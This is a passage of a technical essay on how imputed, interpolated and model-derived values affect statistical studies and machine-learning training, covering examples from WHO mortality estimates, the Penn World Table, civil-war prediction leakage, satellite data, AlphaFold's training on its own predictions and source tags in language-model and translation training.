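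The slope is right in this example because the agency fitted it to real data. If income mattered less where data are missing, as it might in oil-rich countries with poor hospitals, the slope would be wrong and the researcher would be too confident in it. Testing a machine-learning model on held-out rows wouldn't reveal this error, because a model with the same predictors can predict the filled-in rows almost perfectly. Studies of change over time are at even greater risk. In WHO's one-survey country, a study of whether economic growth after 2012 reduced maternal deaths would mostly recover the regression's assumption about income.

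The error goes the other way for causes left out of the regression, as it did for the union wage gap. Suppose some countries hand out a drug against bleeding after childbirth that cuts maternal deaths by 20%. If its use is unrelated to the three predictors, the filled-in values reflect none of its effect. A table with 40% of its values filled in would show a cut of only 12%.

Careful users can work around these problems because WHO publishes its database and code, which let them go back to the surveys and registration records. WHO also publishes 80% uncertainty intervals, such as 718 to 1,540 for Nigeria's 2023 estimate of 993. If someone copies only the column of best estimates into a training corpus, all of this is lost.

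### How growth rates change between versions

GDP, one of the predictors above, is also partly a model's output. The Penn World Table, a standard source for comparing countries, converts national figures into common international prices. In *Is Newer Better?*, Johnson, Larson and colleagues (2009) compared versions 6.1 and 6.2 of the table, released four years apart. Equatorial Guinea was the slowest-growing of 40 African countries between 1975 and 1999 in version 6.1, but the second fastest in version 6.2.

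The two versions used the same round of international price surveys and very similar national accounts, but the difference between their 29-year average growth rates had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Average growth was only about 1.6% a year. Compounded over 29 years, a gap of 1.1 points changes a country's final income by 37%. For single years, the standard deviation was 5.4 points.

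The table's makers calculate GDP in international prices directly only for a benchmark year, which was 1996 for both versions. For other years, they extrapolate from it using the combined growth rates of consumption, investment and government spending. Errors accumulate, so the figures change more between versions the further they are from 1996. They also change more for small countries and for those with poor data. The makers graded data quality from A to D, and all the major differences in long-run growth between versions were in countries graded C or D, which made up 147 of the 179 graded.

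Countries' revisions to their own accounts had little to do with the changes in growth rates. The way the makers processed the accounts, apparently by joining series from several sources, mattered more.

To see whether this affects research, Johnson and colleagues reran 13 prominent growth studies on version 6.2. Nine gave much the same results, and four changed substantially. One of the four had found that countries with volatile growth grow more slowly, but the link was no longer statistically significant in the new data. It had already become weak when they limited the original data to countries in both versions. Another had found that the chance death of a leader affects growth in autocracies but not in democracies, and the new data gave the reverse. A third had listed episodes of sustained growth. Of the 100 episodes that met its criteria in at least one version, only 65 did so in both.

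Studies that used annual data were generally less robust than those using long averages, so a ten-year growth rate is probably a safer training target than an annual one. Keeping the version number with the data would also help people check whether a pattern also appears in another version. Johnson and colleagues warn against assuming that the latest version is the most accurate.

### A test that contained its own answers

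Filled-in country data can also invalidate the test of a model, as happened in research on predicting civil wars. In 2016, Muchlinski and colleagues reported that a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, outperformed logistic regression, the older standard method. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, found that the advantage came from how Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in missing values.

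More than 95% of the values in the test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values there. Muchlinski and colleagues filled in the training and test sets together, using a method that took into account whether a war had started. If a test country had stayed at peace, the method would tend to fill in a value for agricultural exports typical of peaceful countries. The random forest could then "predict" peace from that value. This error, in which information about the right answers gets into the inputs, is called *leakage*.

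The leak also helped the random forest more than it helped logistic regression. In the original training data, countries at war and at peace had overlapping levels of agricultural exports. The filled-in levels didn't overlap, and those for peace were bunched in a narrow band. A random forest can learn that peace goes with a particular band, while logistic regression can learn only that the risk of war rises or falls with exports.

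Two later studies, one by Colaresi and Mahmood and one by Wang, reused the filled-in training data and also reported large advantages for machine learning. The table shows each study's best results before and after Kapoor and Narayanan corrected them. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random case where war began than to a random case where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

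| Study | Machine learning, reported | Machine learning, corrected | Logistic regression, reported | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The corrected scores are better for comparing methods than for judging how predictable civil wars are. A test set with 95% of its values missing is poor however carefully someone fills it in, and Kapoor and Narayanan don't endorse using it. For the two later studies, they filled in the training and test sets separately but kept the original imputation method. That method requires the outcomes, so the corrected scores for these studies may still be somewhat too high.

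The reused file also had "peace" filled in for 777 rows where the original dataset didn't record whether a war had started. An origin flag would have let later users exclude those rows. Kapoor and Narayanan found the leakage only by going through the data and code, because none of it was visible in the papers.

They also built a simulation to isolate the effect. It has 1,000 cases where war begins and 1,000 where it doesn't, with a single predictor, GDP, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 for the war cases and 0 for the others. They put half the cases in a test set, deleted between 0% and 95% of the GDP values, and filled the gaps with the same faulty method. The random forest's test accuracy, averaged over 100 runs, rose as they deleted more data.

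Accuracy should have fallen as more values went missing. With complete data, the best rule is to predict war whenever GDP is above 0.5, which is right 69% of the time. With 95% of the values missing, the best possible accuracy is 0.05 × 69% + 0.95 × 50%, or about 51%, if the filled-in values contain no information about the outcome. If every filled-in value revealed the outcome, accuracy could reach 98%.

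### Weather maps and satellite estimates as economic data

Economists often add weather data to their country tables, taking it from maps based on station readings. Some of these maps contain a place's long-term average when no station is close enough, so the weather there appears exactly normal. If this happens at random in 40% of months, the map will show only 60% of the warming that El Niño brings to a region.

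The same map does less harm when used to predict something else, such as crop yields. Months with exactly average weather don't change the slope of the fitted line, though they add no information about it. But the gaps aren't random if stations close because of war or budget cuts, which also affect farming.

Satellite estimates of variables such as income or forest cover have more complicated errors. Proctor, Carleton and Sum (2026), in *Parameter recovery using remotely sensed variables*, describe them with the equation

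estimate = θ + λ × truth + u

Here θ is a constant shift and u is the remaining error. The factor λ is usually below 1, because prediction models tend to pull extreme values toward the average. If a researcher uses the estimate as the outcome in a regression on x, and the true slope is β, the result on average is

λβ + cov(x, u) / var(x)

In the US data, λ was 0.47 for income. A programme that raised incomes by $1,000 would therefore seem to raise them by $470, if u were unrelated to the programme.

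The second term matters when the error depends on x. Suppose a forest-cover model was trained on few examples of roads through dense forest, and so predicts too little forest near every road. A study based on its estimates would overstate how much forest is lost to roads. When the estimate is the predictor, the slope can be too large or too small. For instance, with λ = 0.5 and no other error, a one-unit difference in the estimate corresponds to a two-unit difference in the true value, so the slope doubles.

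Proctor and colleagues measured how much satellite estimates distort regression results, using data from 40,000 one-kilometre squares across the United States. They had both reference values and satellite estimates for six variables, including income, population density and forest cover. They ran simple regressions between pairs of variables, first with reference values for both and then with satellite estimates for one, and compared the slopes for 40 pairs.

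| | Estimate as predictor | Estimate as outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Median bias, uncorrected | 23% | 10% |
| Median bias, corrected | 2% | 2% |
| Slopes off by more than 25%, uncorrected | 49% | 29% |
| Slopes off by more than 25%, corrected | 6% | 6% |

Without correction, fewer than a quarter of the 95% confidence intervals contained the slope from the reference values. With correction, more than 90% did. Most of the bias came from errors that depended on the other variable in the regression, as in the road example. (The reference values for forest cover and night lights also came from satellites, but leaving those two variables out gave similar results.)

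The correction is *multiple imputation*, which fills each gap several times. Like prediction-powered inference, it needs an anchor sample, here the 12,000 squares where Proctor and colleagues let the method see the reference values. With the satellite estimate as the predictor, it works like this:

1. In the anchor sample, fit an equation that predicts the true value from the satellite estimate and the outcome.
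2. Use it to fill in the true values elsewhere, adding random variation to reflect the uncertainty in the equation and the scatter around it. Repeat this to make several complete datasets.
3. Run the regression on each dataset and average the slopes. The standard error includes the disagreement between the datasets as well as the usual sampling error.

Step 1 uses the outcome to fill in a predictor. Doing so ruined the civil-war test because that test scored predictions, which requires hiding the test outcomes from every step, including imputation. Step 1 is meant for estimating a relationship, so the filled-in values need to preserve that relationship. Leaving out the outcome would weaken it, much as leaving out union membership weakened the wage gap.

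The correction helps less when the anchor sample is small. With 180 anchor squares instead of 12,000, the median bias after correction was 13%. That was lower than the uncorrected bias of 23% when the estimate was the predictor, but higher than the uncorrected 10% when it was the outcome. In the outcome case, the method needed about 500 squares to be worthwhile. Field surveys may also cover mainly richer or more populated places, in which case the anchor squares may not resemble the rest.

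Proctor and colleagues applied the correction to four previously published studies, and the coefficients changed by between −49% and +78%.

### Weighting official growth by its quality

Where national accounts are poor, satellites can also help estimate GDP growth. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, combine official growth with growth predicted from changes in the brightness of lights at night:

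estimated growth = w × official growth + (1 − w) × growth predicted from lights

If the errors of the two figures are independent, the best weight follows the same rule as in the thermometer example:

w = L / (L + A)

L is the error variance of the prediction from lights and A is the error variance of the national accounts, so the weight depends on the quality of each country's accounts.

Suppose official growth is 7%, growth predicted from night lights is 3%, and that prediction is typically wrong by 1.5 points. If the national accounts are typically wrong by 0.5 points, they get a weight of 0.9 and the combined estimate is 6.6%. If they are also typically wrong by 1.5 points, they get a weight of 0.5 and the estimate is 5%. Henderson and colleagues arrived at roughly equal weights for countries with poor accounts. For countries with good accounts, the working-paper version of *Measuring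 Economic Growth from Outer Space* concludes that lights add little.

Nobody observes true growth, so the two error variances are hard to separate. The data provide three numbers (the variance of official growth, the variance of lights, and their covariance), but there are four unknowns: the variance of true growth, the two error variances, and how strongly lights respond to growth. Choosing a weight therefore requires an outside assumption, for instance about how accurate the best national accounts are.

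As in data assimilation, the weighting removes only part of a constant error, such as when one government consistently overstates growth. If every country overstated growth by the same amount, the weighting wouldn't reduce the error at all, because the average level of the predictions from lights is set by official growth figures.

Night lights are also useful as an independent check. *Newer need not be better* uses them to evaluate versions of the Penn World Table and the World Bank's World Development Indicators. This check works only if the figures being tested don't already incorporate lights. Growth estimates that incorporate lights would also be a bad choice for studying whether rural electrification raises growth, because new street lamps would raise the estimates even if nobody's income had changed.

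## Numerical models told which values were measured

Henderson and colleagues combined official growth figures with satellite data using weights they had calculated beforehand. A machine-learning model can learn a similar weighting from examples if the data identify which values are measurements. Developers can mark those values with an extra input, or weight each value in training by its origin.

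### An extra column for each gap

The missing-indicator method marks filled-in values in an extra yes-or-no column. Suppose a hospital wants to predict infections from a blood test, and doctors skip the test for patients who look well. Filling the gaps with the average result makes these patients look like typical tested patients. With the extra column, a model can learn that untested patients have a lower risk.

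Van Ness, Halpin-Gregorio and colleagues (2022), in *The Missing Indicator Method*, worked out how a linear model uses the extra column. They shift the outcome and the input so that each averages zero, then fill the gaps with zero. With a single input, the best linear prediction is

slope × value, where the value is observed

average outcome among the cases with gaps, where it is missing

Adding the indicator doesn't change the slope. If the gaps are unrelated to the outcome, the average in the second line is zero and the indicator has no effect. Van Ness and colleagues prove that an uninformative indicator also gets zero weight when there are many inputs, provided the gaps are completely random and there is enough data.

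Uninformative missing-value indicators can do harm when data is limited. In simulations with 10,000 rows and 1,000 inputs, linear models did worse with an indicator for every input than with a selected few when most of the gaps were uninformative. The selection method keeps an indicator only if a statistical test finds that the outcome differs between rows with and without the gap. With fewer inputs, the indicators were a safe choice. They improved linear models and neural networks on nearly all of 12 real datasets from which the team had deleted values, and on three prediction tasks using hospital records with natural gaps.

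XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, gained little from indicators when the team filled each gap with the column's average. The filled cells in a column then all contain the same number, so the trees can identify them without indicators. Indicators helped more when a sophisticated method filled each gap with a different, plausible value.

### Why a label can help when gaps are random

In *Imputation for prediction*, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) deleted 20% or 50% of the values in 19 datasets completely at random. The gaps therefore contained no information about the outcome, yet indicators still generally improved the predictions. This is consistent with the proof, which applies only to linear models.

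Electricity demand, for example, is high on cold days because of heating and on hot days because of air conditioning. Suppose temperature is scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the extra demand is the temperature squared. If a reading is missing and the analyst fills in 0, a model that treats the 0 as a real measurement will predict no extra demand. But the day could have been hot or cold, and the average extra demand over all days is 1. An indicator that marks the reading as missing lets the model correct the prediction by adding 1. Otherwise, the model has to fit a curve that is close to 0 on both sides of the average temperature and jumps to 1 exactly at it. If demand rose in a straight line with temperature, filling in the average would already give the right prediction, and the indicator wouldn't help.

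Le Morvan and Varoquaux suggest jumps like this as the explanation. They also shuffled the indicators within each row to test whether they only convey how many values are missing. The shuffled indicators made the neural networks worse and left XGBoost's performance unchanged, so the benefit depends on knowing which values are filled in.

Better imputation improved predictions only slightly. Le Morvan and Varoquaux measured accuracy by R², the share of variation explained. Raising the R² of the imputed values by 0.1 typically raised the R² of the final predictions by 0.01 or less. For XGBoost, switching from filling gaps with the average to one of the best imputation methods raised the R² of predictions by about 0.0075. Imputation quality generally mattered even less when the model also received indicators of which values were missing.

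More accurate imputation can even be a disadvantage if imputed values aren't labeled. When Le Morvan and Varoquaux made the chance of a gap depend on the missing value itself, better imputation slightly worsened the predictions of XGBoost and of SAINT, a neural network for tables. This is probably because a plausible estimate is harder to recognize as a filled-in value than a column average is. By the same reasoning, a good reanalysis is harder to distinguish from observations than a crude one.

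When half the values were missing at random and there were no indicators, XGBoost did best with the gaps left unfilled. At each branch, the software tries sending the cases with missing values each way and keeps the better choice. Modellers may often overlook this option. In Chen and Cummings's survey, 27 of the 70 participants said they had used algorithms that accept missing values, but only six proposed one for the hypothetical tables.

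### How old a reading is

A yes-or-no indicator treats a blood pressure carried forward for ten minutes like one carried forward for ten hours. Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, introduced a model called GRU-D that also receives the time since each variable's last reading. It fills a gap with

γ × last reading + (1 − γ) × average

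where γ falls from 1 toward 0 as the reading ages. If a patient's last heart rate was 110, the average is 80 and γ has fallen to 0.5, the model uses 95. It learns from the training data how fast γ should fall for each variable, and it fades its memory of the patient's earlier condition in a similar way.

Che and colleagues compared GRU-D with simpler versions of the same kind of network on two collections of intensive-care records. The task was to predict which patients would die in hospital. The scores are AUCs, where random guessing gives 0.5.

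| Treatment of gaps | MIMIC-III | PhysioNet |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.819 | 0.820 |
| Last reading carried forward | 0.825 | 0.816 |
| Average, plus indicator and time since last reading | 0.838 | 0.816 |
| GRU-D | 0.853 | 0.842 |

On PhysioNet, adding the indicator and the time as plain inputs didn't improve these predictions, although it helped when the network predicted four outcomes at once. GRU-D received the same information and did better on both collections, so the way a network uses a label also matters. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of up to 0.014.

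A more recent hospital study, *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (Gao, Albu and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller benefit. It predicted bloodstream infections from 30,862 periods in which patients at a Belgian hospital had a central venous catheter. Filling in fixed values and adding indicators gave an average AUC of up to 0.782, compared with 0.776 for filling in the median or the most common value and 0.768 for regression imputation. Adding indicators to the more sophisticated methods brought the best score to only 0.783.

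These indicators partly record doctors' habits, which can change. If the hospital began testing everyone, the model would treat patients who look well as though a doctor had been worried enough to test them. Gao and colleagues warn about such shifts, but they couldn't measure the damage because they split their training and test patients at random from the same two years at the same hospital.

### Unequal errors between groups

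Imputation can also be less accurate for one group of people than for another. Jeong, Wang and Calmon (2022), in *Fairness without Imputation*, prove this for the simplest case, in which every gap gets the same number. They choose the number that minimises the average squared error over all the missing values. The difference between the two groups' errors is then

|(p₁ − p₀)(m₁ − m₀)² + v₀ − v₁|

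where p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the missing values, m₀ and m₁ their true averages, and v₀ and v₁ their variances.

Suppose two groups of 100 workers have average wages of 20 and 30 euros, with a variance of 25 in each group. Forty wages are missing in the first group and ten in the second, so the first group has 80% of the missing wages. The best single number to fill in for all of them is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 22 euros. The mean squared error is then 2² + 25 = 29 for the first group and 8² + 25 = 89 for the second. The difference is 60, which matches the formula.

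In this example, the group with fewer gaps gets the less accurate values. But nobody can calculate the 22 in practice, because it depends on the missing wages. An analyst would normally use the average of the 150 reported wages, which is 26 euros. The errors are then 61 for the first group and 41 for the second, so the group with more gaps also gets the less accurate values.

The theorem covers only the imputed values. A second theorem covers models trained on them. It shows that such a model can have equal errors in training but unequal errors in use if someone then fills the gaps differently, for instance with the average of the new data. A third shows that no single imputation method can guarantee a fair and accurate result for every type of model. This result is less worrying than it sounds, because its proof relies on an extreme case where one type of model ignores the imputed variable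 and so fails regardless of the imputed values.

Experiments are therefore needed to test whether trained models inherit the unequal errors. Jeong and colleagues built decision trees that accept missing values directly and penalise differences between groups, and compared them with three existing fairness methods applied after imputation.

- On COMPAS, records of criminal defendants in Florida, the new trees were more accurate than the alternatives at the same difference in error rates between Black and white defendants.
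- On Adult, a set of census records, they tied with one of the existing methods.
- On a survey of US high school students, they were more accurate when the permitted difference was fairly large, but an existing method reached a smaller difference.

The gaps in the first two datasets were artificial. Jeong and colleagues deleted the number of prior offences for 40% of Black defendants and 10% of white ones, rates they chose so that an ordinary model would have clearly unequal errors. The school survey had real gaps, with the education of a student's second caregiver missing for 51% of students from under-represented minorities and 36% of white and Asian students. The new trees also used a different learning algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from avoiding imputation. The better evidence is that the same fairness algorithm sometimes gave very different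 results depending on the imputation method.

Deleting incomplete rows instead can make a dataset less fair. In *Fairness and Missing Values*, Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2019) examined Adult, a version of the Florida data and the passenger list of the *Titanic*. They found that favourable outcomes were usually spread more evenly between groups in the incomplete rows than in the complete ones. Several popular software libraries for fairness research delete incomplete rows, so they may be removing the fairer part of the data.

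### Training on predicted protein structures

Protein research has used model-derived training targets on a much larger scale. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. When *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) described AlphaFold 2, laboratories had determined the shapes of around 100,000 different proteins, but biologists knew billions of amino-acid sequences. Jumper and colleagues first trained a network on the laboratory structures and used it to predict the shapes of 355,993 other sequences. They then trained a new network with the same design from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from the predictions and 25% from the laboratory structures.

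This ratio gives the measurements little extra weight, since simply pooling the predictions with 100,000 laboratory structures would have made 78% of the examples predictions. The comparison is rough because sampling from the laboratory set also favoured proteins with few close relatives. A confidence filter therefore had to provide most of the protection against bad predictions.

For each pair of residues, the network gives a probability for every possible distance between them. The blog post *ssl for cofolding part2 synthetic data in cofolding* explains that the filter compares these probabilities with the typical distances between residues equally far apart along the chain in 1,000 random sequences. A small difference means the network has learned little about that pair. The filter averages the difference over each residue's neighbours, up to 128 positions away on either side. It excludes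 residues that score below 0.5 from the training loss, so a protein's well-predicted core can be used without its uncertain ends.

A network trained on its own predictions from the same inputs would learn very little. Here, the first network received all the related sequences the team had found for each protein. The second received only a sample of them, and often only part of the chain, so it had to make the same prediction from less information.

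AlphaFold 2 can reach high accuracy from laboratory structures alone, but Jumper and colleagues report that adding the predictions "considerably improves" accuracy. They tested the effect of individual components on 87 protein domains from CASP14, a blind test, and on 2,261 more recent laboratory structures. Both test sets contain observed structures, so copying the first network's mistakes would have lowered the score, which makes the result stronger evidence than a weather model's score against ERA5. However, the comparison tests the predicted structures as a whole, so it doesn't separate the effect of the filter from that of the 75% share.

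The filter can't remove an error that the first network made with high confidence. AlphaFold 2's published confidence score, which is a different measure from the filter's, had a correlation of 0.76 with actual accuracy on 10,795 laboratory structures newer than the training data. That makes it a good guide to quality, but some confident predictions can still be wrong. The network is also much less accurate on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other chains.

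Later projects have adapted the method. *OpenProteinSet* describes OpenFold, a reproduction of AlphaFold 2 that trained on 270,000 predicted structures as well as laboratory ones. OpenFold scored 73.8 out of 100 on 90 domains from the next blind test, against 74.6 for AlphaFold 2, a difference well within the uncertainty. AlphaFold 2 itself had produced the predicted structures, so OpenFold wasn't an independent reproduction.

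Confidence filters can be much stricter when a project needs only one kind of structure. *NeoaPred*, a system that predicts which fragments of tumour proteins the immune system will recognise, kept 7,860 of 48,930 predicted structures. *trRosettaRNA*, which predicts the shapes of RNA molecules, preserves the uncertainty of predictions in its training targets. For about 13,000 RNA chains, those targets are the probabilities that an earlier version gave to different distances and angles.

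Predicted structures can also lack information that comes with measurements. *Predicting Structural Susceptibility of Proteins to Proteolytic Processing* describes a model that predicts where enzymes can cut a protein. Adding AlphaFold structures to its training data improved its predictions. But the developers had to drop inputs such as the B-factor, an experimental quantity that reflects how much an atom's position varies, because predicted structures don't have one.

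### Weighting a reanalysis by its uncertainty

Christensen and colleagues recommended something similar for weather models, which is to give doubtful ERA5 values less weight in training. The usual way to do this is to divide each squared error by the value's estimated error variance:

loss = average of (prediction − target)² / variance

This is the inverse-variance rule from data assimilation. The variance could come from the spread of ERA5's ten parallel runs or from the number of nearby stations.

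If the weights differ between mornings at the same place, they can reduce an intermittent error. Take the Ethiopian fault, a false warming of about 3 K on 7.2% of mornings. If ERA5's spread left the faulty mornings with 78% of the normal weight, the bias of a model that forecast the average would fall from 0.22 K to

(0.072 × 0.78 × 3) / (0.928 + 0.072 × 0.78) = 0.17 K

A filter that caught every faulty morning would remove the bias completely, so the benefit of weighting depends on how well the uncertainty estimate identifies the errors.

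Constant errors, such as ERA5's 4 K warm bias over winter sea ice, are harder to reduce. If every value there got a tenth of the normal weight, a sufficiently flexible network would still learn to be 4 K too warm, because multiplying all the prediction errors at one place by the same number doesn't change which prediction makes their sum smallest. Lower weights could help if the network has to use the same parameters for the ice and for well-observed regions, because it would then fit the well-observed regions more closely. But the bias would shrink only if what the network learns from those regions also holds over the ice.

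WeatherNext 3 uses separate outputs for station readings and analyses, which avoids having to choose one weight for both kinds of target. But this approach also requires readings from places such as the ice, or from places similar enough for the correction to carry over.

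## Language models trained on text with source labels

A language model trains by predicting each word, or piece of a word, from the text before it. Any origin label it receives is therefore more text, such as a tag, a web address or a warning at the top of a document. The model can use the label to predict that document better and still answer later questions as if the document had no label.

Most of the labels researchers have tested identify a source or mark whether something is true. The exceptions are the tags in the translation experiments below, which record how a sentence was produced. None of the experiments labels a number as measured, interpolated or simulated, which is the distinction that matters for ERA5 temperatures or imputed wages.

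### Learning which tag to rely on

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tests whether a model can learn from experience that one label is more reliable than another. The researchers took 4,000 famous people and wrote six questions about each, such as when the person was born and what they did. They then replaced most of the names with random aliases, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". Short texts called definitions link each alias to a name. Each definition consists of a tag, the alias and the name. The tag is a random six-character string that initially means nothing to the model.

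The experiment fine-tunes a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, which means training a finished model further on new text. It has two training stages and a test:

1. In the first stage, the model trains on definitions and on questions with answers. About 1,000 people have definitions with a reliable tag, and the answers about "xyz" really are true of Cleopatra. Another 1,000 have definitions with an unreliable tag. A definition may link "abc" to Socrates, for example, while the answers about "abc" fit somebody else.
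2. In the second stage, the model trains only on definitions of new people, about 320 for each tag. All of these definitions are true, and there are no questions, so the tag is the only hint of reliability.
3. The researchers then ask the model all six questions about the new aliases.

The model answered questions better when the new definition had the reliable tag. It had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference was in how much it used them to answer questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times with new random tags, so the tags' spelling can't explain the result. They call the effect *implicit meta-learning*, meaning that the model learned how much to learn from definitions with each tag, although the training wasn't designed to teach it that.

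The effect depends on how well the tag predicts accuracy. When each tag was right half the time, the tags had no effect. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed the false definitions under it more than the true definitions under the other tag, even though the answers in its training data contradicted the false ones. A label that is usually right can therefore make the remaining errors more harmful. The same could happen in a corpus that labels all its weather data "observations" when some of the values are forecasts.

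Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as small but significant, and the effect has several other limits.

**Model size.** The effect first became noticeable at about one billion parameters and grew in larger models. This may be because small models have learned fewer facts, rather than because they learn differently. A model with no information about Socrates can't detect that the answers don't fit him. In a simpler version of the experiment that used numbers instead of people, a 70-million-parameter model trained from scratch showed a weak effect. An image-recognition network also showed the effect.

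The effect was reliable only when the person's name came last in the definition. Language models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", so a definition that gives the name before the alias does little to help them answer questions about the alias.

When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen before than on those with the reliable tag. They can't explain this, though the reliable tag did better when they merged the two training stages into one.

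The effect weakened as batch size increased, and it practically disappeared when every update used the whole dataset. Overall accuracy also fell, so the cause is unclear.

The researchers found a partial explanation in the direction of the small parameter changes that each training text causes. Before the second stage began, they compared the change that each new definition would cause with the change from the correct answers about the same person. The directions were more similar for definitions with the reliable tag, so learning one of these definitions also improves the answers. The cause of the similarity is still unknown.

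The model probably doesn't look up the tag when it answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, and it could not identify which tag a person's definition had carried. If that holds more generally, a label can influence what a model learns without being recoverable from the model later.

Another experiment replaced the random tags with the words "is" and "is not", and skipped the first stage. The model linked aliases to names better after training on "is" statements than on "is not" statements, but it did no better on questions about the people's attributes, such as their nationality. The ordinary meaning of the words had less effect than training on examples that showed which tag was reliable.

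### Two sources that disagree

In the experiment above, each person had only one definition. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, on conflicting descriptions. They invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot's task differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions without a source, which agreed with one outlet or the other. The researchers then asked the model about the remaining 20.

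When TechNews was right about all of the first 40 chatbots, the model gave TechNews's version for 98% of the test chatbots. It did so for 100% when TechNews was right 90% of the time, and for 92% when TechNews was right 75% of the time. When each outlet was right half the time, the model gave TechNews's version 60% of the time.

At 75%, the model chose the more reliable outlet nearly every time instead of copying each outlet in proportion to its reliability. This is the best policy for someone who has to name a single task. For a quantity such as temperature, a weighted average of the two sources would usually be better, but this experiment can't show whether a model would learn to calculate one.

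The model also only had to recall what the chatbots do. Berglund and colleagues ran early experiments where the model had to act on the more reliable description, for example by answering in German, but the results were inconclusive.

### Tags on machine-made sentences

Translation systems learn from pairs of sentences, and most languages have too few human translations. *Back-translation* creates more pairs. To train an English-to-German system, developers first train a German-to-English one and use it to translate a large amount of ordinary German text into English. In each new pair, the input is the model-derived English sentence and the training target is the original German sentence, written by a person. This is safer than the reverse, as it is when ERA5 fields are used to predict satellite images.

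In *Tagged Back-Translation*, Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019) put a tag in front of every machine-made input sentence. The table shows their BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one. The German and French figures are averages over several years of test data.

| Training data | English–German | English–Romanian | English–French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing sentence pairs only | 32.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
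| With machine-made pairs, untagged | 33.1 | 32.6 | 29.2 |
| With machine-made pairs, scrambled | 34.7 | 32.0 | 33.8 |
| With machine-made pairs, tagged | 34.8 | 33.0 | 34.1 |

In French, the machine-made pairs lowered the score by 3.6 points without the tag and raised it by 1.3 points with it. This is the largest benefit from a label in any of these translation experiments, but each version was run only once. Caswell and colleagues suspected a fault in their French set-up, because an earlier study had reported higher scores.

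The row for scrambled sentences reports a test of why the tag works. Earlier researchers had dropped and shuffled words in the machine-made sentences and thought this helped by making the input more varied. Caswell and colleagues suspected that it helped only by marking which sentences were machine-made. They scrambled the human-made German pairs as well, so that scrambling no longer distinguished the two kinds. The score fell to 32.1, and adding a tag to the machine-made sentences raised it to 33.5.

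When the system is in use, its input has no tag, so the system treats it like the ordinary sentence pairs. Setting the imputation flag to "reported" in the wage example has the same purpose. The tag may also help when models train repeatedly on each other's output, which can lead to model collapse. After another round of back-translation in both directions between English and Romanian, the tagged system gained 0.7 points and the untagged one lost 0.1. Caswell and colleagues warn against reading much into such small differences, and the tagged German system gained nothing from the extra round.

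Marie, Rubino and Fujita (2020), in *Tagged Back-translation Revisited*, found that systems trained on large amounts of untagged back-translation pick up traits of machine-translated text. They get better at translating already translated text but can get much worse at translating original writing. Tagging prevents this damage. A test set of translated sentences could therefore favour the untagged system, much as scoring against ERA5 favours models that copy its errors. Marie and colleagues recommend always tagging back-translations, although they found systems with little training data much less vulnerable.

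Other experiments found smaller benefits or none:

- In *Tag-less Back-Translation* (2019), a tag improved English–German by 1.88 points but made little difference for English–Vietnamese. Training in two stages, first on machine-made pairs and then on authentic ones, beat the tag in both languages. It also relies on knowing which data are which, but it uses the information to order the training instead of showing it to the model.
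- *Enhanced back-translation for low resource neural machine translation using self-training* (2020) put the tag on pairs whose *target* was machine-made. The machine-made data improved the system by more than 10 points, but the tag made no significant difference.

A single tag records only that a sentence pair is machine-made. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which describes Meta's system for 200 languages, also tested more specific tags. The training data included three kinds of automatically produced pairs: existing sentences that software had matched because they looked like translations of each other, back-translations from a neural network, and back-translations from an older statistical system. The paper scores translations by their overlap with human translations in characters and words, and higher scores are better.

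| Tags in the training data | From English | Into English | Into English, languages with least data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 54.8 | 48.4 |
| One tag for all three kinds | 44.0 | 55.5 | 50.5 |
| A separate tag for each kind | 44.2 | 55.9 | 50.9 |

Most of the gain came from having any tag. Separate tags added only 0.2 to 0.4 points, and they did slightly worse than a single tag when translating from English into the languages with the least data (34.0 against 34.2). Still, this is the closest test of a detailed origin label on text, and the detail helped slightly on average. The large gains for languages with little data seem to conflict with what Marie and colleagues found. However, Meta trained one model on all the languages together, so languages with few sentences shared parameters with languages that had many back-translations.

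### Web addresses in pretraining

Translation tags are applied to sentence pairs for one task. *Pretraining*, the first phase in which a language model learns from a huge collection of documents, is much broader, and the easiest label to obtain for each document is its web address.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) studied an artificial corpus in which useful documents were mixed with junk. As Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the result, putting a fixed string in front of the useful documents made the model better at answering questions about them. The string could be a domain name such as wikipedia.org. A document counted as useful if documents about its subject appeared often, whether or not it was true, so the model may have learned only which information was worth storing and not whether to trust it.

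*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) applies the idea to real web pages. For the first 90% of training, each document begins with the domain name of its source site. Documents in the last 10% omit the domain name so that the model also works on ordinary prompts, which seldom start with a web address.

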